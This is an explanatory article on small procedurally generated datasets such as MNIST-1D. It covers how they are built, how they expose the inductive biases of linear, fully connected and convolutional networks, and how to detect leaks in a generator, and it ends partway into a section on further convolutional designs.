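# Small synthetic image-like datasets for testing interpretability methods and inductive biases

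## Why researchers build toy images, and the concepts needed to read the results

A procedurally generated dataset is a set of examples produced by a computer program, whose author can change settings such as the position of a pattern or the amount of noise. Machine-learning researchers use small datasets of this kind to study how different models learn and to test methods meant to explain a model's output. Many of these datasets are image-like, meaning that their values have an ordered layout (a grid of pixels or a single line of numbers), neighbouring values tend to be correlated, and a local pattern can appear in different positions. The best-known, MNIST-1D, consists of lines of 40 numbers whose shapes loosely resemble the digits 0 to 9.

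The name refers to MNIST, a collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, each a grey image of 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers. According to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), MNIST was the point of reference for comparing learning algorithms for over a decade. But nearly every model now does well on it. *Scaling Down Deep Learning with MNIST-1D* (Greydanus and Kobak, 2024) reports 94% test accuracy for a linear classifier, the simplest of the usual models, and more than 99% for both a fully connected and a convolutional network. Those two networks process images very differently, but researchers can learn almost nothing from the scores about how much that difference matters.

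### What MNIST scores leave open

The simpler models look worse in other published results. *THE MNIST DATABASE* (LeCun, Cortes and Burges) lists test errors from experiments published between 1998 and 2012, and *Fashion-MNIST* (Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf, 2017) reports results for a large set of standard classifiers on the same digits.

| Test accuracy on MNIST (%) | Linear classifier | Fully connected network | Convolutional network |
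|---|---|---|---|
| Greydanus and Kobak | 94 | above 99 | above 99 |
| LeCun and colleagues, original training images only | 88.0 | 95.3 to 98.5 | 99.05 (LeNet-5) |
| Xiao and colleagues | about 91 to 92.9 | about 97 | not tested |

A linear score near 92% is probably the better one to remember; *Experimental Investigation of Time Series Classification using a Self-Pulsing Microring Resonator Network* (2025), a study of optical hardware, reports 92.03%. So accuracy on MNIST differs by six or seven percentage points between linear classifiers and networks, but very little among the networks. In LeCun and colleagues' list, a fully connected network with 800 hidden units misclassifies 1.6% of the test digits and LeNet-5, an early convolutional network, misclassifies 0.95%, a difference of 65 digits out of 10,000.

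The training recipe can close the gap between fully connected and convolutional networks. When researchers added elastically distorted copies of the training digits, the error of an 800-unit network fell to 0.7%, below that of LeNet-5. With the same kind of distortion, a six-layer fully connected network and a deep convolutional one each reached 0.35%. A good score on MNIST may therefore come from the architecture or from the extra images, and the score alone does not show which. The ranking of classifiers seems sound, but it does not explain why some do better than others. Yadav and Bottou's *Cold Case* examined 50,000 MNIST test digits that nobody had distributed before, and found that published error rates were slightly off but the order of the classifiers was broadly reliable.

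Part of the explanation is how LeCun and colleagues prepared the digits. They scaled each one to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels and placed its centre of mass in the middle of the 28 by 28 field. The bar of a 7 therefore falls on roughly the same pixels in every image, and even a nearest-neighbour classifier, which only compares images pixel by pixel, gets 95% or more right. Because the patterns hardly move, a network built to recognise a pattern wherever it appears has little chance to show an advantage.

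Greydanus and Kobak complain that MNIST is too easy, too large, and hard to modify. Its 70,000 images hold about 55 million numbers, compared with 200,000 in the default version of MNIST-1D. The difference matters to anyone who trains hundreds of models to compare settings, or who runs one training process inside another. Researchers also cannot easily get more digits from MNIST or change the noise in them.

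Existing alternatives to MNIST solve only some of its problems. Fashion-MNIST, which replaces the digits with pictures of clothing, is harder (logistic regression, a linear classifier, scores 84% on it and a small fully connected network 87%), but it is exactly the same size as MNIST and just as fixed. The tiny point clouds included in software libraries take little compute, but they have only two coordinates per example and no neighbourhood structure, so they cannot test anything about images. MNIST-1D keeps that structure and is much smaller than MNIST, and the accuracies of a linear classifier and a convolutional network on it differ by 62 percentage points. Greydanus and Kobak compare MNIST to the fruit fly, a cheap and fast-breeding animal that geneticists used for much of their early work before the Human Genome Project, and they propose MNIST-1D as a smaller dataset for the same role.

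### Linear classifiers and fully connected networks

A very small dataset is enough to show how the models differ. Each example is a signal of eight samples, numbered 0 to 7, all zero except for two neighbours. The task is to classify the signal as a "rise", where the two neighbours are 1 then 2, or a "fall", where they are 2 then 1.

A linear classifier multiplies each sample by a weight, adds up the products and compares the sum with a threshold *t*:

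*s* = *w*₀*x*₀ + *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*₇*x*₇, and the answer is "rise" if *s* > *t*.

(With ten classes, the model computes ten such sums and picks the largest.) If the pair is always at samples 3 and 4, the weights *w*₃ = −1 and *w*₄ = 1, with zeros elsewhere, give +1 for a rise and −1 for a fall, so a threshold of 0 separates the classes perfectly.

If the pair can sit anywhere, a rise that starts at sample *k* scores *w*ₖ + 2*w*ₖ₊₁, and a fall there scores 2*w*ₖ + *w*ₖ₊₁. The rise scores higher only if *w*ₖ₊₁ is larger than *w*ₖ, so the weights have to grow from left to right. But then a fall near the right end, where all the weights are large, scores higher than a rise near the left end, so no single threshold separates rises from falls. Since no set of weights solves the task, more training data doesn't help. MNIST is closer to the fixed-position version because its digits are centred.

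A fully connected network, also called a multilayer perceptron or MLP, has one or more layers of hidden units between the input and the answer. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of all the inputs and passes the result through a nonlinear function, commonly one that replaces negative values with zero. Such a network can solve the task with the moving pair. For example, one hidden unit can multiply sample 0 by 1 and sample 1 by 2, add the results, and subtract 4. A rise at that position gives 1 + 4 − 4 = 1, a fall there gives 2 + 2 − 4 = 0, and a pair anywhere else gives zero or less. With seven such units, one for each possible position, the outputs add up to 1 for every rise and 0 for every fall.

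The network can represent this solution, but training may not find it. The seven units need the same two weights in seven different places, and nothing in the architecture links them. Plain gradient descent adjusts each first-layer weight in proportion to the input it multiplies, so an example with the pair on samples 0 and 1 changes no weight attached to the other six samples, which are all zero. The network therefore has to learn each position from examples at that position. According to course notes from Princeton University, the same is true of photographs, where a fully connected network has no built-in way to recognise an object that has moved and needs large amounts of data to learn that it is the same object.

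### Convolution, locality and weight sharing

A convolution applies one small set of weights, called a filter, at every position in turn. With the filter (1, 2), the signal 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 0, 0, 0 produces the responses

0, 0, 2, 5, 2, 0, 0,

where the 5 marks the window in which the filter and the rise coincide. For a fall in the same place the responses are 0, 0, 4, 4, 1, 0, 0. The largest response is 5 for a rise and 4 for a fall, so the two weights of the filter and a threshold between 4 and 5 do the work of the seven separate hidden units.

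The saving comes from locality and weight sharing. Locality means each response depends only on a small window of the input, and weight sharing means every window uses the same weights. A locally connected network has the small windows but separate weights for each, which makes it useful for finding out how much each property contributes.

Dive into Deep Learning's *From Fully Connected Layers to Convolutions* derives the convolution from these ideas, starting with a fully connected layer that maps eight samples to eight hidden units through 64 weights. A shifted input must give an equally shifted output. An input with a single 1 at sample *k* produces, apart from constant terms, column *k* of the weight table. Moving the 1 to sample *k* + 1 produces the next column, so that column must equal column *k* moved down one row. Each weight can therefore depend only on the offset between input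 and hidden unit. There are 15 offsets, from −7 to 7, so 15 free weights remain. If each unit may use only its own sample and the two next to it, 3 remain. For a layer that maps a 1,000 by 1,000 pixel image to a grid of the same size, the same steps reduce a trillion weights to about four million, and then to 9 for a 3 by 3 pixel window.

So among linear layers, only those that share weights behave this way under shifts. The proof assumes a grid without edges, so on a finite image the property is exact only away from the borders.

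### Equivariance, invariance and pooling

Two words for behaviour under shifts are easy to confuse. Write *T* for the operation that shifts a signal by some distance, and *f* for the model or layer. Translation equivariance means

*f*(*T x*) = *T f*(*x*):

when the input shifts, the response shifts with it. Translation invariance means

*f*(*T x*) = *f*(*x*):

when the input shifts, the output stays the same. If the rise in the example moves two samples to the right, the responses become 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 5, 2. The peak has moved two places as well, so the convolution is equivariant. The largest response is still 5, so the maximum over all positions is invariant.

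Taking that maximum is a form of pooling, which summarises a window of responses as one number and has no weights to learn. Maximum pooling keeps the largest value, and average pooling takes the mean. For a window containing 0, 1, 3 and 4, they give 4 and 2. When the window covers the whole signal or image, the operation is called global pooling. The responses to the rise and the fall, as printed above, both add up to 9, so average pooling cannot distinguish the two classes. An average of weighted sums is still a weighted sum of the inputs, which is why convolutional networks apply a nonlinear function before averaging. Subtracting 4 from each response and setting negative results to zero leaves a single 1 for the rise and only zeros for the fall, so average pooling can then distinguish the classes too.

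Pooling over small windows falls well short of translation invariance. Dive into Deep Learning's *Pooling* tests it on a four-by-four grid with a single nonzero response, divided into two-by-two blocks. Moving the response from the first column to the second changes nothing, because both lie in the same block. Moving it to the third column moves the output to the next block. This pooling also keeps only one value per block, and keeping every second value can distort a signal badly. For example, 1, 0, 1, 0 becomes all ones or all zeros, depending on a shift of one sample. Even with global pooling at the end, a network that skips positions in its earlier layers is exactly invariant only to certain shifts. The common description of convolutional networks as "translation invariant" is therefore true of some designs and approximate for the rest.

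Invariance can also be the wrong property. Suppose each image shows one digit in one cell of a three-by-three grid, and the task is to name the cell. A convolutional network that averages every response over the whole image discards the digit's position, which a fully connected network can still use.

### Inductive bias

If the eight-sample signals used for training all have their pair on samples 3 and 4, all three models can classify them without error. The models may still classify a rise at samples 1 and 2 differently, because the training data contain no information about it. A convolutional network with global pooling must classify it the same way as a rise at samples 3 and 4, whatever filter it has learned. In the other two models, the result depends on weights that the training data did not affect.

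A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one solution over others that fit the training data equally well. The idea predates modern neural networks. Gordon and desJardins quote Mitchell's 1980 definition of bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" beyond agreement with the examples. The term is not a criticism, since a learner without any such preference could not generalise to new cases. Architecture is the most visible source of inductive bias, but Greydanus's *Scaling down Deep Learning*, the blog post that preceded the MNIST-1D paper, also counts design choices that make the optimisation better behaved.

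### What a generated dataset adds

In natural images, many things vary together. A digit written by another hand may be thicker, more slanted and differently proportioned, and any of these differences could cause a change in accuracy. A researcher who generates the images can change one factor and hold the others fixed. They can let the pair in the example move or keep it in place, or add noise or leave it out, and train the same models each time. If accuracy changes by more than it does between repeated runs, the altered setting is the cause.

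One particularly useful change is the shuffled control, which reorders the positions in every example by the same random rule. This preserves all the information but breaks up the spatial layout. A fully connected network trained from scratch should do as well as before, because its architecture makes no use of which inputs are adjacent. A convolutional network should do worse if its advantage came from the layout, and the size of the drop measures how much of the advantage did. Greydanus argues that researchers should scale a system up only after they have isolated and understood the causes at work in it, but researchers disagree about whether findings from toy data carry over to large models.

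Generated data also provide a known answer for checking explanations. Image models are often explained with an attribution map, which scores each input pixel by how much it mattered to the output. For a photograph of a dog, nobody has an independent list of the pixels the network used, so a map that highlights the head can look convincing and still be wrong. In the signals with a rise or a fall, only two of the eight samples carry information about the label, even if the other six are filled with random noise. Those two are the ground-truth pixels, so researchers can measure how much of the map's total score falls on them.

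The program determines where the information is, but not how much of it a trained model uses. If the pair is always at samples 3 and 4, sample 4 alone is enough to tell a rise from a fall, because it is 2 in every rise and 1 in every fall. A model can therefore ignore sample 3 and make no errors. A correct attribution map for that model gives sample 3 a score of zero, even though it is one of the two ground-truth pixels.

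## How a generator is written: templates, shifts, noise and label rules

The program that generates MNIST-1D starts with the label. It has ten templates, one per digit, each a hand-made line of 12 numbers. To produce a 7, it takes the template for 7 and changes it at random in several ways. The program uses no MNIST images, although *Exploring the Performance of ML/DL Architectures on the MNIST-1D Dataset* (Beebe, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) at one point describes MNIST-1D as a conversion of them.

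Many generators treat a class as one pattern seen under random distortions, and *Radon cumulative distribution transform subspace modeling for image classification* (2020) gives a formula for the idea. If φₖ(*x*) is the template of class *k*, every example of the class has the form

*g*′(*x*) φₖ(*g*(*x*)),

where *g* is a random change of the coordinate *x* and *g*′ is its derivative. For a shift by μ, *g*(*x*) = *x* − μ and *g*′(*x*) = 1, so the example is simply the template moved by μ. For *g*(*x*) = 2*x* the pattern becomes half as wide, and the factor *g*′ = 2 makes it twice as tall, which keeps its total the same. MNIST-1D has no such correction for width.

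### The steps in order

The MNIST-1D program appends between 36 and 60 zeros to the template to make room for shifting the digit. It then shifts the sequence by a random number of places, up to 48. The shift is circular, as Beebe and colleagues specify, so values pushed off one end reappear at the other. Next, the program multiplies the sequence by a random factor, adds Gaussian noise (random numbers from a bell curve centred on zero) and adds a straight line with a random slope. A Gaussian filter of width 2, which replaces each value with a weighted average of the values around it, makes neighbouring values similar, as they are in photographs. Finally, the program resamples the sequence to 40 points. By default it makes 4,000 training and 1,000 test examples.

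Descriptions of the dataset differ on what the filter smooths. Beebe and colleagues say the filter is applied to the whole sequence after the noise is added. The project's package page, *The MNIST-1D Dataset*, lists "correlated noise" and "iid noise" as separate transformations, where "iid" means that each point gets its own independent random number. Filtered noise would no longer be independent, so the program probably smooths one batch of noise by itself and adds it to an unsmoothed digit. Anyone rebuilding the dataset from a written description should check this, because a filter of width 2 reduces a one-sample spike from a height of 1 to about 0.2 and would badly blur a 12-point template.

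Smoothing also makes the noise weaker. A filter of width *s* reduces the standard deviation of independent noise by a factor of about √(2*s*√π). When *s* is 2, this factor is 2.7, so a standard deviation of 0.25 falls to about 0.09. The correlation between two smoothed values *d* samples apart is about exp(−*d*²/(4*s*²)), which for the same *s* is 0.94 for neighbours and 0.37 at a distance of four. The smoothed noise forms a background of gentle bumps a few samples wide, similar in width to the strokes of a digit.

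### A short generator and one worked example

The following pseudocode follows these steps in order and smooths the noise separately. The range of the random factor is a choice made for this example.

```
make_example(label):
    x = template[label]                             # 12 points
    p = random integer from 36 to 60
    x = x followed by p zeros                       # 48 to 72 points
    x = x shifted right, circularly, by a random integer from 0 to min(48, p)
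    x = x * random number from 0.8 to 1.2
    x = x + smooth(normal noise of scale 0.25, width 2)
    x = x + normal noise of scale 0.02
    r = 0.75 * random number from -0.5 to 0.5
    x = x + straight line from -r/2 to r/2
    return x resampled to 40 points, label
```

The limit min(48, *p*) is an addition that keeps the digit in one piece, because the digit can't move further than the number of zeros behind it. Without the limit, a shift of 40 on a line with only 36 zeros (48 points in total) would leave eight points of the digit at the right-hand end and wrap the other four around to the left.

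Suppose the template for 2 is a hump followed by a dip:

0, 0.3, 0.6, 0.6, 0.3, 0, 0, −0.3, −0.6, −0.6, −0.3, 0.

The heights in this example are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. The program draws *p* = 41, so the sequence has 53 points, numbered 0 to 52. It draws a shift of 20, which puts the digit on samples 20 to 31, and a factor of 0.9, which lowers the top of the hump from 0.6 to 0.54. The slope is *r* = 0.26, so the added line runs from −0.13 at sample 0 to 0.13 at sample 52.

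At sample 28, in the dip, the digit contributes −0.54 and the sloping line 0.01. If the smoothed noise there is 0.09, the value is −0.44 (leaving out the small independent noise). Sample 8 lies outside the digit, so the template contributes nothing, but smoothed noise of −0.07 and −0.09 from the sloping line give it a value of −0.16.

To turn 53 points into 40, the program reads the line at intervals of 52/39, or 4/3, of a sample, and interpolates between samples where necessary. Sample 28 becomes point 21 of the finished signal and sample 8 becomes point 6. Without noise and slope, the digit occupies points 15 to 23 with the values

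0, 0.36, 0.54, 0.27, 0, −0.18, −0.54, −0.45, −0.09.

Resampling complicates tests of translation invariance. If the shift had been 21 instead of 20, the digit would have moved by three quarters of a point, and the hump's values would be 0.09, 0.45, 0.54, 0.18 instead of 0, 0.36, 0.54, 0.27. A convolutional network with global pooling gives exactly the same output only when the pattern moves by whole points, which in this example requires changing the shift by a multiple of four samples. Small differences in output between shifts can therefore come from the generator rather than a fault in the network.

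To make two examples that differ only in position, a researcher has to keep every other random draw the same. This is easy to get wrong if all the random numbers come from one stream, because an extra draw for one setting changes every draw after it. Storing the drawn values with each example avoids the problem. It also records the digit's location, which researchers need for testing attribution maps.

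### What each setting controls

The padding, shift, filter width and dataset size match the 2024 description of MNIST-1D, while the noise and slope scales below are the 2020 version's defaults.

| Setting | Default | What it controls | What happens at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | 36 to 60 zeros | Room to move, and the width of the digit after resampling | The digit fills all 40 points and has no background |
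| Maximum shift | 48 places | Where the digit starts | Every digit starts at the left edge, so fixed weights can match it |
| Variation in height | random factor | How tall the digit is | All copies of a template have the same height |
| Correlated noise | 0.25 | Bumps that a model can mistake for strokes | The background is flat apart from the slope and fine jitter |
| Independent noise | 0.02 | Fine jitter from point to point | The signal becomes slightly smoother |
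| Slope | 0.75 | A tilt across the whole signal | The baseline stays level, so absolute height is more informative |
| Filter width | 2 | How wide the bumps in the noise are | All noise is independent, and averaging neighbours removes much of it |

The program also has a switch for the shuffled control, which is off by default, and a seed, a number that fixes all the random draws so that the same seed should produce the same dataset. Ecosyste.ms' *mnist1d*, an index entry that reproduces the project's instructions, mentions a frozen copy for checking that a newly generated dataset matches the one in the paper.

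Some settings have more than one effect. More padding, for example, lets the digit move further but also makes it smaller. With 36 zeros of padding, the digit takes up a quarter of the line, or 10 of the final 40 points, and with 60 zeros it takes up a sixth, or fewer than 7. *The MNIST-1D Dataset* recommends large padding and translation values for studying the advantage of a translation-invariant model, but a drop in accuracy could then come from either the smaller digits or the larger shifts. Keeping the padding fixed and changing only the maximum shift gives a cleaner comparison.

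With all the random changes turned off except padding and shift, the generator can make at most 12,250 different signals (10 templates × 25 paddings × 49 shifts). A dataset of a few thousand examples will contain some of them more than once, and a model can get a test example right from memory if the training set contains a copy. The eight-sample signals of the previous section are an extreme case, since only 14 exist. Counting the test examples that have an exact copy in the training set takes one line of code.

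### Label rules

In MNIST-1D the label is the number of the template, and the later steps only add variation that a good classifier ignores. The tetromino generator used for testing attribution maps is similar, but uses shapes made of four squares instead of digits. Other generators draw the image first and compute the label from it, for example according to whether the digit lies in the left or right half, or whether two patterns match.

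The label rule also determines which inductive bias helps, because it can make the label depend on position, as in the three-by-three grid of the previous section. Some generators use a pattern simple enough that mathematicians can prove how many examples each architecture needs, as in the moving-signal task. Others put two cues in every image, each of which predicts the label, to find out which one a network uses.

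### Random generators and factor grids in two dimensions

The same steps work for images. *Understanding when spatial transformer networks do not support invariance* (2020) studies networks that learn to move and rotate their own inputs. Its generator places an MNIST digit at a random location in a 60 by 60 image, where the 28 by 28 digit field fits in 33 × 33 = 1,089 positions. The generator also cuts a 6 by 6 square out of each of six random training images and scatters the squares over the picture. These fragments contain pieces of real strokes, so a network can't find the digit just by detecting ink.

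The distribution of a setting matters as well as its range. In a separate test of size, the researchers scaled the digits by a factor drawn uniformly on a logarithmic scale from 0.5 to 4, so each doubling (0.5 to 1, 1 to 2, 2 to 4) was equally likely. A uniform draw on a linear scale would have put 57% of the digits between 2 and 4 and only 14% between 0.5 and 1, and the average accuracy would mostly have reflected performance on large digits.

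A factor grid involves no random draws. Its author lists the values of every factor and renders each combination once. The standard example is dSprites, which DeepMind released in 2017. It consists of black and white images of 64 by 64 pixels, each showing one shape: a square, an ellipse or a heart. There are 6 sizes, 40 rotations, 32 horizontal positions and 32 vertical positions, so the number of images is

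3 × 6 × 40 × 32 × 32 = 737,280.

Because every combination appears exactly once, the factors are balanced, so hearts and squares have the same average size and position. By contrast, in a random sample of *n* examples, two unrelated settings show a chance correlation of about 1/√*n*, or 0.016 for the 4,000 training examples of MNIST-1D. A grid also contains pairs of images that differ in only one factor, such as the same heart at the same size and rotation one step to the right, so researchers can measure how a model's internal values respond to each factor separately.

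Each factor added to a grid multiplies the number of images, so adding brightness with ten levels to dSprites would bring it to more than seven million images. The images have no noise, and each factor can take only the listed values. Some combinations also look alike. A square looks the same after a quarter turn, so a model can't fully recover its rotation from the picture. For most questions about architecture, a random generator is more convenient because it produces as many or as few examples as the experiment needs.

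Splitting a grid at random into training and test images makes the test very easy, because nearly every test image has a neighbour in the training set that differs by one step in position or rotation. High accuracy on such a split shows that the model can fill in gaps between known images, but it is little evidence of how the model would treat an unfamiliar position. To test that, the researcher has to remove a whole range of positions from the training set.

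### Errors that ruin a test, and how to find them

A generator can run without errors and still produce data unsuited to the intended test. This can easily happen when the classes differ in total brightness. In the eight-sample example, a rise (1, 2) and a fall (2, 1) both add up to 3. If the fall were (3, 1) instead, it would add up to 4, and a linear classifier could separate the classes by giving every sample the same weight, wherever the pair sat. A researcher might then wrongly conclude that linear models handle moving patterns well.

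Such a difference can be enough to identify the class even when it is too faint to see. Suppose one class is brighter than the other by 0.1 at each of 40 points, and each point has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.25. A threshold on a single point is right only 58% of the time. Summing the 40 points raises the difference to 4 but the standard deviation of the noise to only 1.6, so a threshold on the sum is right about 90% of the time.

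One way to detect the problem is to train a classifier on only the total of each example's values. If the label is supposed to depend on shape, the accuracy should be no better than guessing. A stricter check is to train on each example's values sorted from smallest to largest, which keeps all the values but removes their original order. Rises and falls pass both checks. MNIST-1D probably wouldn't, because some digits are mostly hump and others mostly dip. Greydanus and Kobak report that logistic regression classifies 32% of its digits correctly, compared with 10% for guessing, and unequal totals may be part of the reason.

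Subtracting each example's own mean removes a difference between the classes in total pixel value, but subtracting the mean of the whole dataset does not, because it shifts both classes by the same amount. The phrase "normalised to mean 0", common in descriptions of experiments, can refer to either.

Position can also reveal the label. For example, one class might have a pattern two samples wide and the other a pattern four samples wide, with the program placing each at random within eight samples. The narrow pattern then has seven possible starting points and the wide one has five. Counting from 0, any pattern that starts at sample 5 or 6 must be the narrow one. Bugs can have the same effect, for example if the program resets its seed at the start of each class and one class uses more random numbers than the other.

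Researchers can look for such leaks by training a classifier on the stored settings (shift, padding, height, slope) without the signals. They can also give all classes the same template, leave the rest of the program unchanged and train the usual models. No shape information remains, so accuracy on ten balanced classes should be close to 10%. With 1,000 test examples the standard error is about one percentage point, so a score well above 12% is a reason to search for a leak. This check can't reveal a brightness difference between the templates, so the test on totals is still necessary.

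Accidental differences between training and test data usually arise when a researcher generates the two sets separately. Suppose the training set uses a maximum shift of 24, but the test set, made later with the default settings, allows 48. About half of the test digits then lie further to the right than any digit the model has seen. A model that scores 95% on familiar positions and 10% on the others gets about 53% overall, which looks like mediocre performance everywhere. Researchers can detect the mistake by comparing the smallest and largest values of each setting in the two sets, or by plotting accuracy against shift, which would show a sharp fall just after 24. Generating one batch and splitting it at random prevents the mistake, and researchers can then test unfamiliar positions on purpose.

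Retuning the difficulty between conditions is harder to notice because it often looks like good practice. Suppose every model scores 100% when the digits stay in one place, so the researcher triples the noise in that condition to tell the models apart. The convolutional network then scores 90% there, compared with 94% on moving digits with the original noise. Movement seems to help the network, but the score for fixed digits is lower only because of the extra noise.

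The settings files of the two conditions should differ in only one line, so comparing them reveals any unintended difference. If the scores are all at the top or bottom of the scale, it is better to vary the noise in both conditions and compare the curves of score against noise. Five noise levels, two conditions, three models and five repeats require 150 training runs, which is a small job for a dataset of this size.

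## What linear, fully connected and convolutional models learn on one-dimensional digits

A linear classifier cannot separate the rises from the falls in the eight-sample example once the pair can move. It also cannot separate any two patterns with equal totals if each can start at every position and wraps round at the end of the line.

### Why a linear classifier fails on moving patterns

To prove this, write the classifier's score for a signal of *n* samples as

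*s*(*x*) = *w*₀*x*₀ + *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₙ₋₁*x*ₙ₋₁ + *b*,

where a positive score means "A" and a negative score means "B". Suppose the classifier is right about all *n* shifts of A and all *n* shifts of B. Now average its scores over the shifts of A. As A moves round the line, each weight multiplies each value of A exactly once, so the average is

(mean weight) × (sum of A) + *b*.

Every score in this average is positive, so the average is positive. For B, the same steps give (mean weight) × (sum of B) + *b*, which must be negative. But if A and B have the same sum, the two averages are equal, so they can't have opposite signs. The classifier must therefore get at least one signal wrong, whatever its weights and however many examples it trained on.

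Take A = (1, −1) and B = (−1, 1), each on a line of eight samples that is otherwise zero. Both patterns sum to zero, so the proof applies. A convolution with the filter (1, −1) has no difficulty with them. When the pair sits on samples 3 and 4, the responses are

0, 0, −1, 2, −1, 0, 0 for A, and 0, 0, 1, −2, 1, 0, 0 for B.

The maximum over positions is 2 for A and 1 for B. Moving the pair moves the responses but leaves the maximum unchanged, so a threshold of 1.5 classifies every signal correctly. (If the pair can wrap round the end of the line, the filter has to wrap round as well.)

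The proof guarantees at least one mistake, but the actual number depends on how the ends of the line are handled. With the weights 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 and *b* = 0, A scores 1 and B scores −1 wherever the pair is in one piece. This classifier gets 14 of the 16 signals right, missing only the two in which the pair is split between samples 7 and 0. If the generator never splits the pair, the classifier makes no mistakes. Steadily falling weights work here because moving a pattern by one sample changes its score by the sum of its values, which is zero for both A and B. By contrast, each step changes the score of the rise (1, 2) or the fall (2, 1) by 3, while the two classes' scores differ by only 1 at any one position.

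Training doesn't necessarily find the weights that get 14 right. Suppose logistic regression starts with all its weights at zero and is trained on the 16 signals equally often. The first update changes each weight in proportion to the sum of the A signals' values at the corresponding sample minus the sum of the B signals' values there. Both sums are zero, so the weights don't move and the classifier stays at chance. A different start or a longer run would not help, because logistic regression's loss is convex and is therefore already at its minimum wherever the updates vanish.

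### The scores on MNIST-1D

MNIST-1D has ten patterns instead of two and adds noise to the signal. Greydanus and Kobak trained and tested linear, fully connected, convolutional and recurrent models on the default dataset. The recurrent model was a gated recurrent unit (GRU), which reads the signal one point at a time and updates a set of stored values at each step, always with the same weights. They also trained all four models on the shuffled control.

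| Test accuracy (%) | Logistic regression | Fully connected network | Convolutional network | GRU | One human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1D | 32 ± 1 | 68 ± 2 | 94 ± 2 | 91 ± 2 | 96 ± 1 |
| MNIST-1D, shuffled | 32 ± 1 | 68 ± 2 | 56 ± 2 | 57 ± 2 | about 30 ± 10 |

For the models, the figure after ± is the standard deviation over three training runs. The gaps between 32% and 68% and between 68% and 94% are far larger than this variation, but the order of the three highest scores is uncertain. The convolutional network leads the GRU by only three points. The human score comes from one of the two researchers, who learned the task from the training set and then classified 500 test signals. His 96% amounts to about 20 mistakes.

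His mistakes resembled those of the convolutional network. Both had the most trouble with 2s and 7s and some trouble with 4s, and neither got any 3s or 6s wrong. The human did worse on 9s and the network on 1s. Because both scored highly, Greydanus and Kobak argue that the network relies on the relative positions of a digit's features rather than on a statistical quirk of the data. That seems likely, but 20 mistakes spread over ten digits are weak evidence. The two could also make similar mistakes for different reasons if noise makes some of the templates hard to tell apart.

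All the models except logistic regression classified every training signal correctly, so the fully connected network's 32% error rate comes from failing to generalize to new signals. Much of this is probably because it sees few examples of each digit at each position. The training set has about 400 signals per digit, and a digit can start at nearly 30 different points of the final line, which leaves about 14 signals per digit and starting point. Those 14 also differ in width, height, slope and noise. The fully connected network has to learn to recognize a digit at a given position mostly from those 14, whereas the convolutional network can use all 400 to train the same filters.

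Comparing signals point by point doesn't work well either. The clean 2 in the previous section's worked example has a hump followed by a dip. If a copy is shifted four points to the right, its hump falls on the original's dip, and the squared differences between the two signals add up to 3.0. The squared differences between the 2 and a flat line add up to only 1.0, so a nearest-neighbour classifier would treat the flat line as the closer match. Greydanus and Kobak saw the same problem across the whole dataset when they plotted it with t-SNE, which places similar examples close together on a two-dimensional map. The MNIST digits formed ten clear clusters, but MNIST-1D showed few.

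The scores may be slightly optimistic. Greydanus and Kobak used early stopping, which keeps the version of a model that did best on held-out data during training. The default dataset has a training set and a test set but no separate validation set. If they used the test set to decide when to stop, every model's score is a little too high, though surely not by enough to affect gaps of 26 points or more.

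### Why logistic regression beats guessing

Greydanus and Kobak don't explain why logistic regression does so much better than the 10% accuracy expected from guessing, so the explanation below is an inference from the proof and the generator's settings.

The proof requires the templates to have equal totals, and as the previous section noted, they probably don't. If the totals differ, a classifier with equal weights everywhere can group the digits by total and do better than chance without telling apart the digits within a group. For example, if ten digits are equally common and the classifier sorts them perfectly into three groups, it gets exactly 30% right by always predicting the same digit within each group.

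The proof also requires every position to be equally likely, which is not true of MNIST-1D. With 60 zeros of padding, the line has 72 samples before resampling, and the 12-sample digit starts somewhere between sample 0 and sample 48. In the middle of the line, every part of the digit appears equally often, so the average over many 2s with balanced humps and dips is zero there. But only the first six values of the template can reach sample 5. In the worked example, these values form the hump, so the average at sample 5 is 1.8/49, or about 0.04. For a digit with the dip first, it would be about −0.04. A linear classifier can use this difference, but it is small compared with the noise, so the totals are probably the more important cause.

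The falling weights that nearly solved the two-pattern task are of little use here, because MNIST-1D adds a line of random slope to every signal. If the weights rise by 1 from each point to the next and are zero in the middle of the signal, the clean 2 in the worked example contributes about −5.4 to the score, while the sloping line contributes about 35.5. The score therefore depends much more on the random slope than on the digit.

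Researchers could test this explanation by changing the generator so that every template sums to zero and the digit is equally likely to start at any position, wrapping round where necessary. Logistic regression's accuracy should then fall to about 10%. If it stayed well above that, the model would be using something else in the data to predict the label.

### The shuffled control

Shuffling has no effect on logistic regression or the fully connected network, and it can't have any. If the shuffle moves point 7 to position 31, a linear classifier's weight for point 7 can be moved there too. When every weight is moved with its point, each shuffled signal gets the same score as before, so any set of weights that works on the original signals has an equally good counterpart for the shuffled ones.

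Apart from random variation between runs, a fully connected network must do equally well on the original and reordered signals. Its random starting weights come from the same distribution for every input, and the training method, Adam, adjusts each weight using only that weight's own gradients, so an input's position in the list makes no difference. This makes the linear and fully connected models a useful check on the control itself. If their scores had dropped, the likely cause would have been a bug, such as reordering the training and test signals by different rules.

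The convolutional network dropped from 94% to 56% and the GRU from 91% to 57%. To see why in the small example, suppose the shuffle puts the eight samples in the order 5, 0, 3, 6, 1, 7, 4, 2. When A is on samples 3 and 4 of the original line, the shuffled line has the 1 at position 2 and the −1 at position 6. When A is on samples 2 and 3, the 1 is at position 7 and the −1 at position 2. The two values are never next to each other, and the distance between them changes as the pair moves. The filter (1, −1) followed by a maximum now gives 1 for every A and every B, so it can't distinguish A from B. A different small filter would not solve the problem, because shuffling has removed the local pattern that made one filter useful at every position.

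The convolutional network beat the fully connected one by 26 points on the original signals but lost by 12 on the shuffled ones. Its whole advantage therefore depended on the signals' layout. Without that layout, its architecture was a handicap, probably because a convolutional network must apply the same weights to every window, even when the windows contain unrelated values. It also has to combine distant values in its later layers, whereas a fully connected network can combine any values in its first layer.

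That 56% is still far above chance, and above the 32% of logistic regression. A convolutional network can still use the totals, and if its last layer has a separate weight for each position, it can learn something about where particular values occur. The human fell to about 30%, plus or minus ten points, because people recognise these digits by their shape and a shuffled signal has no recognisable shape.

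### Residual, temporal and dilated networks

Beebe and colleagues added three more convolutional designs to the comparison in February 2026. All three end with global average pooling and a linear layer.

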